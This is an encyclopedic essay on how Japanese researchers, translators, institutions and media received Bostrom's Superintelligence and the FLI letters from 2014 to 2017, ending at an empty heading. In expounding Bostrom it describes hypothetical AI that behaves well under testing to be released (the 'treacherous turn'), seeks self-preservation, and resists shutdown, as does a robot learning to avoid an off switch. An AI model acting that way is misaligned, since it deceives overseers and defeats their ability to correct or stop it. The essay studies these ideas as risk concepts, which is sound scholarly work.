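# How Japan received English-language writing on superintelligence risk, 2014 to 2017

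## The English-language argument and the Japanese institutions it reached

Between 2014 and 2017, researchers, journalists and officials in Japan read and argued over a small body of English-language writing about the dangers of very intelligent machines. The central work was *Superintelligence*, a book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. Its subject, superintelligence (超知能), is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. According to Wikipedia, the book came out on 3 July 2014 in Britain and on 1 September in the United States. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published two shorter documents, an open letter in January 2015 and the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017.

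When these texts reached Japan, some researchers there were already trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (汎用人工知能), meaning a system able to handle the range of problems a human can, including ones its designers did not foresee. Japanese audiences were also already discussing the far future of AI in terms taken from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

### Bostrom's argument in five steps

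In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom conveys the stakes by comparing humanity's possible future with the present position of gorillas, whose fate depends more on people than on what gorillas do.

1. Machines may reach human level. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, quotes its cautious estimate of a "fairly sizeable chance" by mid-century, with much earlier and much later dates also possible.

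2. Improvement may then be fast. The book treats the growth of a system's intelligence as "optimization power" (the effort going into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard improvement is). At first human developers supply the effort. Past a crossover point the system supplies most of it, so that each gain adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance does not rise just as quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion (知能爆発), and the leading project might become a singleton, a single agent with decisive power over the whole world.

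3. Intelligence does not guarantee benign goals. This is the orthogonality thesis (直交仮説): almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, means by intelligence something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could have that skill in abundance and remain unmoved by moral truths, even if such truths exist.

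4. Most goals reward the same means. Under the name of instrumental convergence (道具的収斂), the 2012 paper lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, better technology and more resources. An agent need not value its own survival to want to survive. It only needs a task that it cannot finish once someone has switched it off.

5. So control has to come first. People are made of usable matter, depend on usable matter, and might get in the way. A superintelligence with indifferent goals could therefore be an existential risk, a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Correcting the machine afterwards may be impossible, which leaves its makers to solve the control problem (コントロール問題), the task of ensuring that a superintelligence does what they want, before they build one.

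The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* divides the possible solutions into limiting what the machine can do and shaping its goals. According to the book, limits are unreliable because a superintelligence would probably find ways of affecting the world that its makers had not thought of, so the remaining option is to shape its goals.

An engineer's natural reply is to test the machine in a closed environment first. Bostrom answers that a sufficiently intelligent machine with bad goals would behave well during the test to get released. He calls the later change in its behaviour a treacherous turn. His answer is hard to refute, which is part of the trouble with it, because if it is right, no record of good behaviour can fully settle whether a machine is safe.

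The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, which the encyclopedia-style entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) traces to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In this scenario, someone gives a very capable system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system bears nobody any ill will, but it will make fewer paperclips if people turn it off and more if it has more metal, energy and computing power. It therefore has reason to keep people from turning it off and to acquire more resources, including the matter in human bodies and farmland.

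Capping the goal does not obviously help. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be quite certain that it counted correctly, and checking again slightly raises the probability of success. Each further check helps less, but the benefit never reaches zero, so the system keeps checking, and acquiring resources to check with, unless some other action has a higher expected value. The book's version has ten paperclips, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12*. The goal is deliberately silly and not frightening in itself, so anything alarming in the story has to come from steps three and four.

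Critics writing in English mostly disputed step two, and Brundage reports three of them. The economist Robin Hanson sees intelligence as a name for many separate mental skills, so a project has no single thing to improve and no obvious way to race ahead of everyone else. Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book, used funding as a stand-in for effort and found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology strongly speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, suggested that growing complexity might keep AI at about human intelligence, only with quicker access to knowledge.

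Even if Hanson's objection is right, the danger remains, but the more likely future would be a multipolar scenario (多極シナリオ), in which several powerful agents coexist and none dominates. The book has a chapter on such futures. Bostrom had already conceded in the 2012 paper that the presence of rival superintelligences might qualify instrumental convergence in ways nobody yet fully understood.

### The milder documents

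The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is a few paragraphs long. Its signatories ask for more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The institute's web page dates the letter 28 October 2015, but it must have been released earlier, because Brundage lists it among pages he consulted on 10 July.

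For the details they point to an attached research agenda. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the published version, divide the computer science into four areas:

- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). The model case is seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a specification.
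- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also do something unwanted ("Did I build the right system?"). A robot vacuum cleaner with orders to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again.
- Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping meaningful human control once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). In the short term this is mainly about vehicles and weapons.

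The agenda also covers unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons, so a reader could support nearly all of it without having thought about superintelligence.

The letter mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. Russell and colleagues discuss superintelligence in the long-term half of their paper, where they cite Bostrom's book and give a mild version of step four, that a system pursuing a task would rationally avoid being switched off. But they claim very little about how likely any of this is. They argue that the chance of AI surpassing people in most cognitive tasks need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest amount of research, much as a small risk of fire justifies home insurance. They quote a 2008–09 panel of American AI researchers that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, and they object to anyone calling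 their agenda "anti-AI".

The letter differs considerably from the book. Bostrom concludes that control must be solved before anyone builds the machine, whereas the signatories say that research is important and timely. Both Bengio and Bostrom signed. A signature on this letter, from Japan or anywhere else, is poor evidence that the signer accepts the five steps. The word "control" also needs care, since in 2015 an engineer could use it for the handover between a self-driving car and its driver.

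The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements from a conference FLI held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. They are voluntary and range from advice on research funding to a call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks.

### What Japan already had

In an interview published by the Future of Life Institute as *Full Transcript* (2017), the AGI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa dates Japan's third AI boom from about 2014. He had been a student during the second, in the 1980s. The third boom was caused by deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Programs that played shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, made the change visible to a wide public. The internet company Dwango staged matches between these programs and professional players, and its chairman watched the professionals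 find it harder and harder to win. In October 2014, the company opened an AI laboratory with Yamakawa as its director.

Japanese discussion of AI also included hopes for industry. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report in the advertising company Dentsu's online magazine, summarises a talk by Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. Matsuo said that Microsoft had cut its image-recognition error rate to 4.9% in February 2015, against 5.1% for people, and that Google had reached 4.8% in March. He expected robots to gain motor skills next, and thought this would suit Japan's strengths in manufacturing, construction and farming better than the data-gathering business in which Google and Amazon led.

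Matsuo gave that talk at the Tokyo Singularity Summit, organised by the magazine *WIRED*. The singularity (シンギュラリティ) is the point at which technical progress, usually driven by self-improving AI, becomes too fast to foresee. In Yamakawa's retelling, Kurzweil forecasts that AI will match one person by 2029 and all of humanity combined by about 2045. Another speaker at the summit, the supercomputer developer Motoaki Saito, promised a "pre-singularity" within ten years that would free people from all the problems of living.

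This is close to Bostrom's first two steps but goes no further. Kurzweil's dates don't indicate what goals the machines would have. A Japanese article from 2015 that discusses the singularity, even anxiously, may therefore not be influenced by Bostrom.

Matsuo, Yamakawa and Yuji Ichisugi, of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), organized a series of open seminars on "whole brain architecture", the idea of building AGI by connecting machine-learning modules in a structure modeled on the brain. The first took place on 19 December 2013, more than six months before Bostrom's book came out, so the Japanese AGI movement did not begin as a reply to him. By the time of the interview, the group had over 4,300 participants on Facebook.

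More formal bodies followed in 2015. AIST set up its Artificial Intelligence Research Center in May. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit that promotes open development of AGI modelled on the brain, was founded in August, according to Arakawa and Yamakawa's 2016 paper of the same name. In September the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI, 人工知能学会) recognised a special interest group on AGI, previously an informal reading group for AGI papers.

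The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) had meanwhile set up an ethics committee, probably in 2014. Matsuo (2017), writing as its chair, gives that year, as do Matsuo and Nishida (2016) in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*. Yamakawa gives May 2015, but the committee's own members are more likely to know. JSAI's slides *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* (2016) ("What the JSAI ethics committee is") list nine members, including the science-fiction novelist Satoshi Hase and a science writer. The slides describe the committee's mission as clarifying AI's good and bad effects on society and discussing them with the public. The committee opened a website on 6 June 2016 and published a draft code of ethics the next day, according to dated JSAI notices.

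The same few people held roles at several of the five institutions with an interest in AGI, so these institutions do not represent five independent opinions about it. Matsuo chaired the ethics committee, was a vice-chair of WBAI, held a visiting post at AIST's centre and attended the 2017 Asilomar conference. Yamakawa ran Dwango's laboratory, chaired WBAI, helped found the AGI interest group and edited JSAI's journal.

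| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2013 | First open seminar on whole brain architecture |
| 2014 | JSAI sets up its ethics committee |
| 3 July 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears in Britain |
| October 2014 | Dwango opens its AI laboratory |
| January 2015 | FLI releases its open letter |
| May 2015 | AIST sets up its Artificial Intelligence Research Center |
| August 2015 | Researchers found WBAI as a non-profit |
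| September 2015 | JSAI recognises the interest group on AGI |
| 7 June 2016 | JSAI publishes a draft code of ethics for AI researchers |
| January 2017 | FLI's Asilomar conference produces the AI Principles |
| 28 February 2017 | JSAI's board approves its ethical guidelines |
| March 2017 | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC, 総務省) holds an international AI forum in Tokyo |
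| October 2017 | FLI publishes its interview with Yamakawa |

### Telling the responses apart

Reception means what readers do with an idea after it has reached them, and a mention shows only that it reached them. Matsuo and Nishida, for example, list FLI, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky) among the organisations abroad that were discussing AI and ethics. The list shows that by 2016 two members of the ethics committee knew who some of the main participants were, but not whether they accepted any of the five steps.

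Someone takes up a step by repeating it with its reason, for instance that a machine would resist being switched off because it could not then finish its task. Reframing keeps the worry but changes the mechanism or the remedy, perhaps by locating the danger in the machine's owners rather than its goals. Dismissal rejects a step, and the grounds given show which one. "Human-level AI is centuries away" answers step one, while "many laboratories will advance together" answers only step two. Silence does not count as dismissal, because a researcher who never mentions the control problem may not have heard of it.

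Real speakers mix these responses. At the Tokyo summit, according to Dentsu-ho's summary, Ichisugi called AI in the short term a mere tool that could not conceivably wipe out humanity, and saw the risk instead in people who might use it for weapons, for crime or to dominate the world. In the medium term, though, he thought a runaway AI more intelligent than people might disable every safety measure by itself, which is very close to steps four and five. The summary gives no reason why a machine would do this, so it is hard to tell whether he had the convergence argument in mind or just a general picture of machines getting out of control. The summary is also a second-hand account, and its English text is an automatic translation, so its exact wording is weak evidence of what he said.

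Similar ideas are weak evidence of influence. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that in the late 1990s he became convinced of the importance of what he called creative intelligence, an idea close to recursive self-improvement, and that he learned only in the late 2000s that others had thought of it long before. A citation, one of Bostrom's own terms, his paperclip example or a record of personal contact would be stronger evidence. Yamakawa had such contact before Bostrom's book was published. Around 2011–12 he answered a survey on AI timelines by Bostrom and others at Oxford.

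## Japanese editions and the words chosen by translators

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Japanese in November 2017, three years and four months after the British edition. The catalogue of Japan's National Diet Library lists the translator as Akira Kurahone (倉骨彰) and the publisher as Nikkei Publishing (日本経済新聞出版社). The Japanese edition has 717 pages and cost 2,800 yen.

Two other English-language books reached Japanese readers sooner. In October 2013 the American author James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, which discusses human-level and superhuman AI and the possibility that it will exterminate humanity. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, published *The Technological Singularity* in 2015. Japanese editions of both are on a Kyoto Prefectural Library reading list dated 27 May 2016, 未来を拓く“人工知能”の世界 ("The world of AI, which opens up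 the future"). The list doesn't include the translators' names.

| Work | First English publication | Japanese edition | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | 22 September 2005 | Short edition, probably 2016 | Over ten years |
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | October 2013 | Diamond (ダイヤモンド社), 2015 | 15 to 26 months |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 3 July 2014 | Nikkei Publishing, November 2017 | 3 years 4 months |
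| FLI open letter | January 2015 | FLI website, 31 October 2017 | 2 years 9 months |
| Shanahan, *The Technological Singularity* | 2015 | NTT Publishing (NTT出版), by May 2016 | 16 months at most |
| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | Date uncertain | Unknown |

FLI's English page for the letter is dated about nine months too late, so the Japanese text may also have gone online earlier than the date on its page. Any Japanese version of the Asilomar Principles published before the end of 2017 followed the English within a year.

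The figure for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is the least useful, because the book may have had an earlier Japanese edition and his ideas had certainly arrived by other routes. In December 2014 the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan ran a New Year feature titled "Only 30 Years until the Singularity?", which makes sense only to someone who has Kurzweil's date of 2045 in mind.

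### Three years without a Japanese text

Until November 2017, Japanese readers had to read Bostrom's book in English or rely on a summary. This was probably a small obstacle for AI researchers. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the language barrier had put Japan at a disadvantage in the early 2000s, but that machine translation had since made recent academic papers almost completely readable. He had also been in contact with Bostrom's group before the book existed.

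Journalists, officials and the general public would have depended more on summaries, which can easily omit the reasons that distinguish Bostrom's argument from a general fear of robots. Oxford University Press offers the English edition on its Japanese website, but the page is undated, so it doesn't show how easily someone in Tokyo could buy the book in 2014.

Most of the institutional work, including JSAI's ethical guidelines and MIC's international forum, came before Kurahone's translation of Bostrom was published, so the people who did that work could not have taken their wording from the published book. They could have read Barrat in Japanese, and by 2016 Shanahan too. If a Japanese text from 2016 warns that machines may wipe out humanity and cites nobody, Barrat is at least as likely a source as Bostrom.

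The National Diet Library's entry for *Superintelligence* shows copies of the 717-page book in at least twelve prefectural and city libraries, from Hokkaido to Nagoya, and classes it as suitable for a general audience. Library records are good evidence that a book was available and of what was on its cover, but poor evidence of whether people borrowed or finished it.

The Kyoto list is slightly better evidence of interest, since a librarian included books by Barrat and Shanahan in a selection of twenty for people who wanted to understand AI in depth. It doesn't show that the librarian agreed with them, because librarians recommend many books they disagree with.

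Yamakawa's account of the debate about jobs shows that a book can be available in Japanese without its ideas being widely accepted. In the FLI interview, he mentions that *Race Against the Machine*, a book about automation and employment, had a literal Japanese translation. Specialists still usually told the media that there were almost no cases of AI taking jobs. He dates wider acceptance of the idea to 2015 but doesn't credit the book for the change.

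### What happened to the titles

Publishers usually make the final decision on titles, so a Japanese title is better evidence of how the publisher hoped to sell a book than of what the translator thought about it. Bostrom's English subtitle is *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The Japanese one is 超絶AIと人類の命運, roughly "Transcendent AI and the fate of humanity". 超絶 means "far beyond everything else" and sounds flashy because people also use it as an intensifier in casual speech. The Japanese subtitle doesn't mention strategies, although the control problem takes up much of the book.

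The publishers' descriptions differ in the same way. Oxford University Press notes that humans have the advantage of moving first and asks whether they could set things up "so as to make an intelligence explosion survivable". In its short catalogue description, the Japanese publisher asks what on earth will happen when an AI far more intelligent than people appears, then announces that the book the whole world is talking about is finally out in Japanese. Someone who read only the Japanese description might expect a book of predictions.

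The main title of Barrat's book became simply 人工知能, "Artificial intelligence". A subtitle may well have kept the "final invention", but the Kyoto list prints only main titles. Barrat's warning therefore appears there alongside seven other books with 人工知能 in their titles, most of them textbooks and reference works.

Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* became シンギュラリティ, "Singularity". Dropping "Technological" loses less than it seems to, because the loanword by itself normally means the technological kind, and Japanese mathematicians and physicists call their singularities 特異点. But the loanword is also associated with Kurzweil's predicted date for the singularity. According to the English publisher's description, from Penguin Random House, Shanahan aims to investigate a range of scenarios, not to make predictions. Imperial College London's announcement of the book also includes a condition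 that the Japanese title omits, which is that the singularity will arrive if machines, cognitively enhanced people or both overtake ordinary humans.

Books that were not about risk also received very different titles in Japanese. George Zarkadakis's *In Our Own Image* came out in September 2015 as *AIは「心」を持てるのか* ("Can AI have a mind?"), with the subtitle "An architecture close to the brain". The catalogue summary presents AI with a mind as the key to saving humanity. The new title would have suited a public that had been hearing about brain-inspired AI since the first whole brain architecture seminar in 2013, but the match may be a coincidence.

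The word "superintelligence" took two forms in Japanese, 超知能 and the loanword スーパーインテリジェンス. The first article in the Information Processing Society of Japan's feature, published on 15 December 2014, has 超知能 in its title, 来たるべきシンギュラリティと超知能の驚異と脅威. The title puns on 驚異 ("wonder") and 脅威 ("threat"), which are both pronounced *kyōi*. In 2016 the Japanese author Tokio Daiba (台場時生) used 人工超知能, "artificial superintelligence", in a book title. Kurahone's edition has the loanword on its cover and in the titles of chapters 2 and 3.

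超知能 combines the characters for "super" and "intelligence", so a newcomer can work out its meaning. The loanword スーパーインテリジェンス sounds more like a product name, but it is clearly associated with Bostrom, whose book uses it in its Japanese title. A catalogue search for 超知能 could therefore miss the main book on the subject, and a Japanese writer who used 超知能 in 2014 may have been thinking of Kurzweil.

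### The vocabulary of the Japanese *Superintelligence*

The online glossary *Japanese translation of AI safety terms* lists the edition's translations of Bostrom's terms, many with page numbers from the hardcover. Its compiler wanted to make it easier to find Japanese discussions of AI safety, "if such things exist". Six of the terms are central to the argument.

| English term | Japanese edition | Back-translation | Kind of rendering |
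|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 知能爆発 | Intelligence explosion | Literal |
| Control problem | コントロール問題 | Control problem | Loanword plus the usual word for "problem" |
| Orthogonality thesis | 直交仮説 | Right-angle hypothesis | Literal, except for "thesis" |
| Instrumental convergence | 道具的収斂 | Tool-like convergence | Literal |
| Treacherous turn | 面従腹背 | Obeying with the face, rebelling in the belly | Existing idiom |
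| Coherent extrapolated volition | 整合性のある外挿的意志 | Consistent, extrapolative will | Literal, as a phrase |

The Japanese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* translates "intelligence explosion" literally, as 知能爆発. The only loss is in the title of chapter 4, which translates the "kinetics" of an intelligence explosion as its 速さ (speed). Kinetics also covers what makes a process fast or slow, which is the subject of most of the chapter.

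The control problem could have been translated as 制御問題 instead of with the loanword コントロール. 制御 is the engineers' word for control, and FLI's Japanese letter uses it for "control theory" (制御理論). Using コントロール separates the new problem from the engineering of thermostats and feedback loops, which is probably helpful. But コントロール is also an everyday word that baseball fans use for a pitcher's accuracy, so an engineer might not recognise the control problem as close to their own field.

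直交仮説 keeps the image of intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, so that a system's position on one doesn't fix its position on the other. The change from "thesis" to 仮説 ("hypothesis") matters more. Hypotheses are usually tested, so a scientist who sees the word may ask whether intelligent systems *tend* to have strange goals. Bostrom claims only that nearly any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, and a survey of existing systems would do little to confirm or refute that.

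道具的収斂 is an accurate translation of "instrumental convergence", but it needs an explanation. 道具 is an ordinary word for a tool, so a reader who sees the phrase alone might think it means tools becoming alike. English readers have a similar difficulty with "instrumental", though that word doesn't suggest a physical tool.

The boldest choice is 面従腹背 for "treacherous turn". It is an old four-character idiom for people who obey their superiors openly and defy them in private. Any educated Japanese reader understands it at once, and it captures the deception well. It leaves out the turn, however, because it describes the long period of pretending and not the moment when the pretending stops.

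It also makes the term almost impossible to search for. According to the glossary, results for 面従腹背 will not be about AI safety; they are more likely to be about office politics.

Coherent extrapolated volition is, roughly, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The Japanese phrase is accurate but clumsy. Its word for "extrapolated", 外挿, is the mathematical term for extending a curve beyond the data, which suits Yudkowsky's meaning. According to the glossary, Wikipedia has a shorter version, 一貫推定意志, or "consistent estimated will". It is easier to say, but "estimated will" could mean a guess about what people want now rather than what they *would* want.

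Some of the less central terms fared worse:

- "Infrastructure profusion" is Bostrom's phrase for a machine turning everything within reach into equipment for its goal. It became インフラの灌流と浪費, "perfusion and waste of infrastructure". 灌流 is a medical word for the flow of fluid through an organ, so someone may have confused "profusion" with "perfusion".
- "Differential technological development" means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. It became 技術開発の差別的進展. In everyday Japanese, 差別的 means "discriminatory", as in racial discrimination.
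- "Timeless decision theory" is a theory of how to make rational choices. It became タイムレス決定論, and 決定論 is the normal word for determinism, the doctrine that everything is settled in advance.

Bostrom's explanations can correct these impressions if people read the whole book, but those who come across one of the terms in an article may not see his explanations.

The glossary is also a poor tool for searching earlier texts. A Japanese author who wrote about orthogonality in 2015 had no published translation of the book to follow, and might have used the English word, a different Japanese one or an explanatory sentence. The absence of 直交仮説 from a paper from that year is therefore hardly evidence that its author didn't know the idea.

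### The control argument in Japanese and back again

These four sentences do not come from the book, but they put a short version of Bostrom's argument into the edition's vocabulary:

> 直交仮説によれば、知能が高くても目標が善良とは限らない。道具的収斂により、ほとんどどんな目標をもつエージェントも自己保存を図る。閉じ込めメソッドで試験しても、AIの面従腹背は見抜けない。だから、知能爆発の前にコントロール問題を解かなければならない。

A deliberately literal translation back into English would be:

> According to the right-angle hypothesis, high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Because of tool-like convergence, agents with almost any goal try to preserve themselves. Even a test using the confinement method will not expose an AI that obeys with its face and rebels in its belly. So people must solve the control problem before the intelligence explosion.

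A careful reader could reconstruct the English argument from the Japanese, but the translated terms make the machine seem a little more like a person. Japanese readers know 自己保存 ("self-preservation") from 自己保存本能, the self-preservation instinct, and 面従腹背 (outward obedience that hides inner opposition) suggests a subordinate with a grudge. Bostrom's argument needs neither an instinct nor a grudge, because the paperclip maximizer has only its goal.

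Someone who objects in Japanese that machines have no survival instinct is responding to the associations of the Japanese wording rather than to the argument. The wording is only part of the cause, because the English term "self-preservation" prompts the same objection.

### The open letter in Japanese

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Japanese* (2017) does not credit a translator. It renders "robust and beneficial" as 堅牢かつ有益な, which is a good match, since 堅牢 describes both solid buildings and dependable software. The translation of the letter's main request is less accurate. It recommends that research aimed at securing increasingly capable AI systems be robust and beneficial, whereas the English says the systems themselves should be.

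This is a much duller request that hardly anyone could object to. The next sentence keeps the requirement that AI systems do what people want, and the last paragraph correctly refers to research on building robust and beneficial AI systems. Someone who reads the whole text can therefore work out the meaning, but anyone who quoted only the main request would have quoted something the English-speaking signatories never asked for.

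The translation also contains a smaller mistake in the history. The letter mentions the 2008–09 "Presidential Panel" of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where "presidential" refers to the association's own president. The Japanese uses 大統領, a word for the president of a country, so readers could easily conclude that the White House had commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI.

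### "Existential risk" and "survival risk"

In an interview, the Future of Life Institute asked Yamakawa what posed the greatest existential risk in this century. He said that a direct translation of "existential risk", as "survival risk", might be hard for Japanese people to understand because the words have different nuances in Japanese.

The English transcript doesn't give the Japanese phrase he had in mind. If it was 生存リスク ("survival risk"), it could be read as the risk of surviving, because the first word in Japanese compounds with リスク ("risk") is often the bad thing that might happen, as in 感染リスク, the risk of infection. The more philosophical word 実存 is no better, since it would make readers think of Sartre. The glossary has no entry for existential risk, so it offers no established alternative.

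Yamakawa explained the idea, taking the term to mean some kind of crisis that threatens human survival. According to the interviewer, the Dwango laboratory's website used Easter Island as an analogy, which needs no special term.

His explanation is clear but covers only half of the concept, because an existential risk can also be a threat to humanity's potential. If a singleton took over the world, kept everybody alive and comfortable, and permanently prevented people from deciding anything important for themselves, Bostrom could count this as an existential catastrophe. A Japanese reader who had learned the term as "a threat to human survival" would have no reason to.

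## Press reports, book reviews and critics

Far more people in Japan read newspapers and watched television than read books about superintelligence. News items from 2014 to 2017 are good evidence of public attention to the subject and of the terms in which people encountered it. They are poor evidence of what AI researchers believed, because journalists report a famous physicist's warning but seldom report that an engineer is unworried.

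The subject had attention by the spring of 2015. In slides dated 31 May 2015, on the website of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, Hitoshi Matsubara of Future University Hakodate lists a lively debate about the singularity as a feature of the current AI boom, along with deep learning and plentiful data. He doesn't list the problem of controlling AI, and his next slide is about games.

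### The warnings of Hawking and Musk

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave his best-known warning about AI in a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014. According to AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), he said that an AI would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people could not compete because they evolve slowly. This is the intelligence explosion, Bostrom's second step. In the interview remarks, Hawking didn't say what such a machine would aim at, or why people should die out if it became more intelligent than them. In place of an explanation, AFP compared the threat to the *Terminator* films, in which machines attack people on purpose.

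Hawking's warning about AI was only one part of the interview. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* closes with his new communication system and his wish to keep his robotic voice, which he regarded as his trademark.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, held a view closer to Bostrom's. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces two of his tweets from 3 August 2014, a month after *Superintelligence* came out in Britain. In one, Musk recommends the book and calls AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In the other, he hopes that humanity is not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed.

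That October, Elon Musk told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. The Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* reports his comparison of AI to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but is wrong. The comparison illustrates the control problem vividly, but a demon is malicious, unlike Bostrom's paperclip maximizer.

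Even a Japanese reporter who translated all these remarks perfectly would have conveyed only step two, an alarming conclusion, and a mention of a demon, because the remarks did not include the reasons in steps three and four.

Web searches turn up no Japanese reports of either man's warnings. Some Japanese outlets probably carried them, but newspapers often keep old articles in paid archives that web searches can miss. A 2016 paper by Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues for JSAI's ethics committee offers slight indirect evidence of Japanese coverage, because it twice spells Musk's name "Elon Mask" in Roman letters. "Musk" and "mask" are both written マスク in Japanese, so whoever typed the name had probably seen it in Japanese.

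### Google's "emergency stop button"

On 8 June 2016 the business newspaper Nikkei ran a story headlined 米Google、AIに「非常停止ボタン」 暴走防止, roughly "Google gives AI an 'emergency stop button' to prevent it running wild". The story was based on a paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

The researchers studied reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn it a reward. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for every box it moves, and an operator sometimes stops it for safety. The robot earns fewer points when it is stopped, so it may learn to avoid the places where the operator intervenes, or to keep the operator away from the off switch. Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues explain that the researchers were looking for ways to ensure that a program would not avoid interruptions, whatever it learned.

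It is easy to put a stop button on a robot, but the robot may have a reason to prevent people from pressing it. This is a small-scale example of Bostrom's fourth step, and it doesn't require a survival instinct. Nikkei's headline mentioned the button and its purpose but left out this difficulty. It also made theoretical research sound like a part that Google had fitted to its products. Many people read only headlines, though the article itself may have explained all this.

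暴走 (*bōsō*) is also slightly misleading about the danger. It is the usual word for a runaway vehicle, and motorcycle gangs are called 暴走族 (*bōsōzoku*). It suggests a machine that has broken down or gone berserk, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's robot would avoid the switch because it had learned its task well.

### NHK's angel or devil

On 15 May 2016, the public broadcaster NHK showed a special called 天使か悪魔か ("Angel or devil?"), in which the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu investigated AI. In its preview, The Japan Times (2016) connects the special with recent victories by Google's go program. Habu visits the program's developers in Britain, an American company whose software diagnoses cancer from images, and a Japanese company trying to give AI emotions. The preview doesn't mention loss of control over AI.

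Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues on the ethics committee cite a different part of the programme, its report on a man in China who had fallen in love with Xiaoice, a chatbot with a female persona. Men like him could not stop using the service. The committee thought this raised a question about human free will, and about companies that might learn to make people buy things, commit crimes or fall in love.

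Loss of control does appear in a description of what is probably the English version. TheTVDB's *Evolving Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an entry in a user-written database, describes an hour-long NHK documentary subtitled "Blessing or Curse" and dates it 24 July 2016. It mentions the game of go, cancer detection and virtual relationships, and says AI has "the potential to run amok". The entry is weak evidence because it doesn't indicate how much of the hour covered this danger or what would cause it.

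The Japanese title's "angel or devil" suggests a being with intentions, while the blessing or curse in the English title is something that happens to people. The English title therefore fits Bostrom's argument about the paperclip maximizer better. "Angel or devil" is a stock contrast, so NHK could have chosen it without Musk's demon in mind.

### The two open letters of 2015

It is not yet known how Japanese newspapers reported FLI's January 2015 letter. Specialists could read about it in JSAI's journal, where Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues list its four research areas and report over 8,000 supporters. They describe the letter's aim as 健全で有益な AI. 有益 means "beneficial", but 健全 means "sound" or "wholesome", and is used to describe healthy finances and suitable entertainment for children. In the next sentence they switch to 頑健, a standard technical word for "robust".

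In July 2015, FLI released a second letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. The signatories feared these weapons even if they selected and killed exactly the people their owners wanted dead, which would not be a control problem in Bostrom's sense. A Japanese reader could therefore support the ban while dismissing the idea of superintelligence.

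We still need to establish how the Japanese press covered this letter, if it did, but the ethics committee's paper shows how some researchers approached the subject a year later. They start with a recent event instead of the letter. In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman by sending in a bomb-disposal robot with explosives attached. An officer controlled the robot remotely, so the researchers doubt that it counts as AI. They call military use unthinkable within Japan and want early international discussion of it elsewhere. They also suggest that Japan might become known for using AI only for peaceful purposes. This would be a national strategy, whereas the letter's supporters wanted a rule for every country. It would also be fairly easy to accept for people who didn't expect to work on weapons.

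Japanese readers could also follow the American debate through trade reports. In May 2016, the New York office of two public bodies, the trade organisation JETRO and the IT agency IPA, published one as ニューヨークだより ("News from New York"). Its subtitle pairs "safety and quality assurance" with "ethics and responsibility". Quality assurance is familiar in a manufacturing country and useful for self-driving cars. But it relies on checking a product before release, and in Bostrom's "treacherous turn" a machine passes the check in order to be released.

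### Jobs and the year 2045

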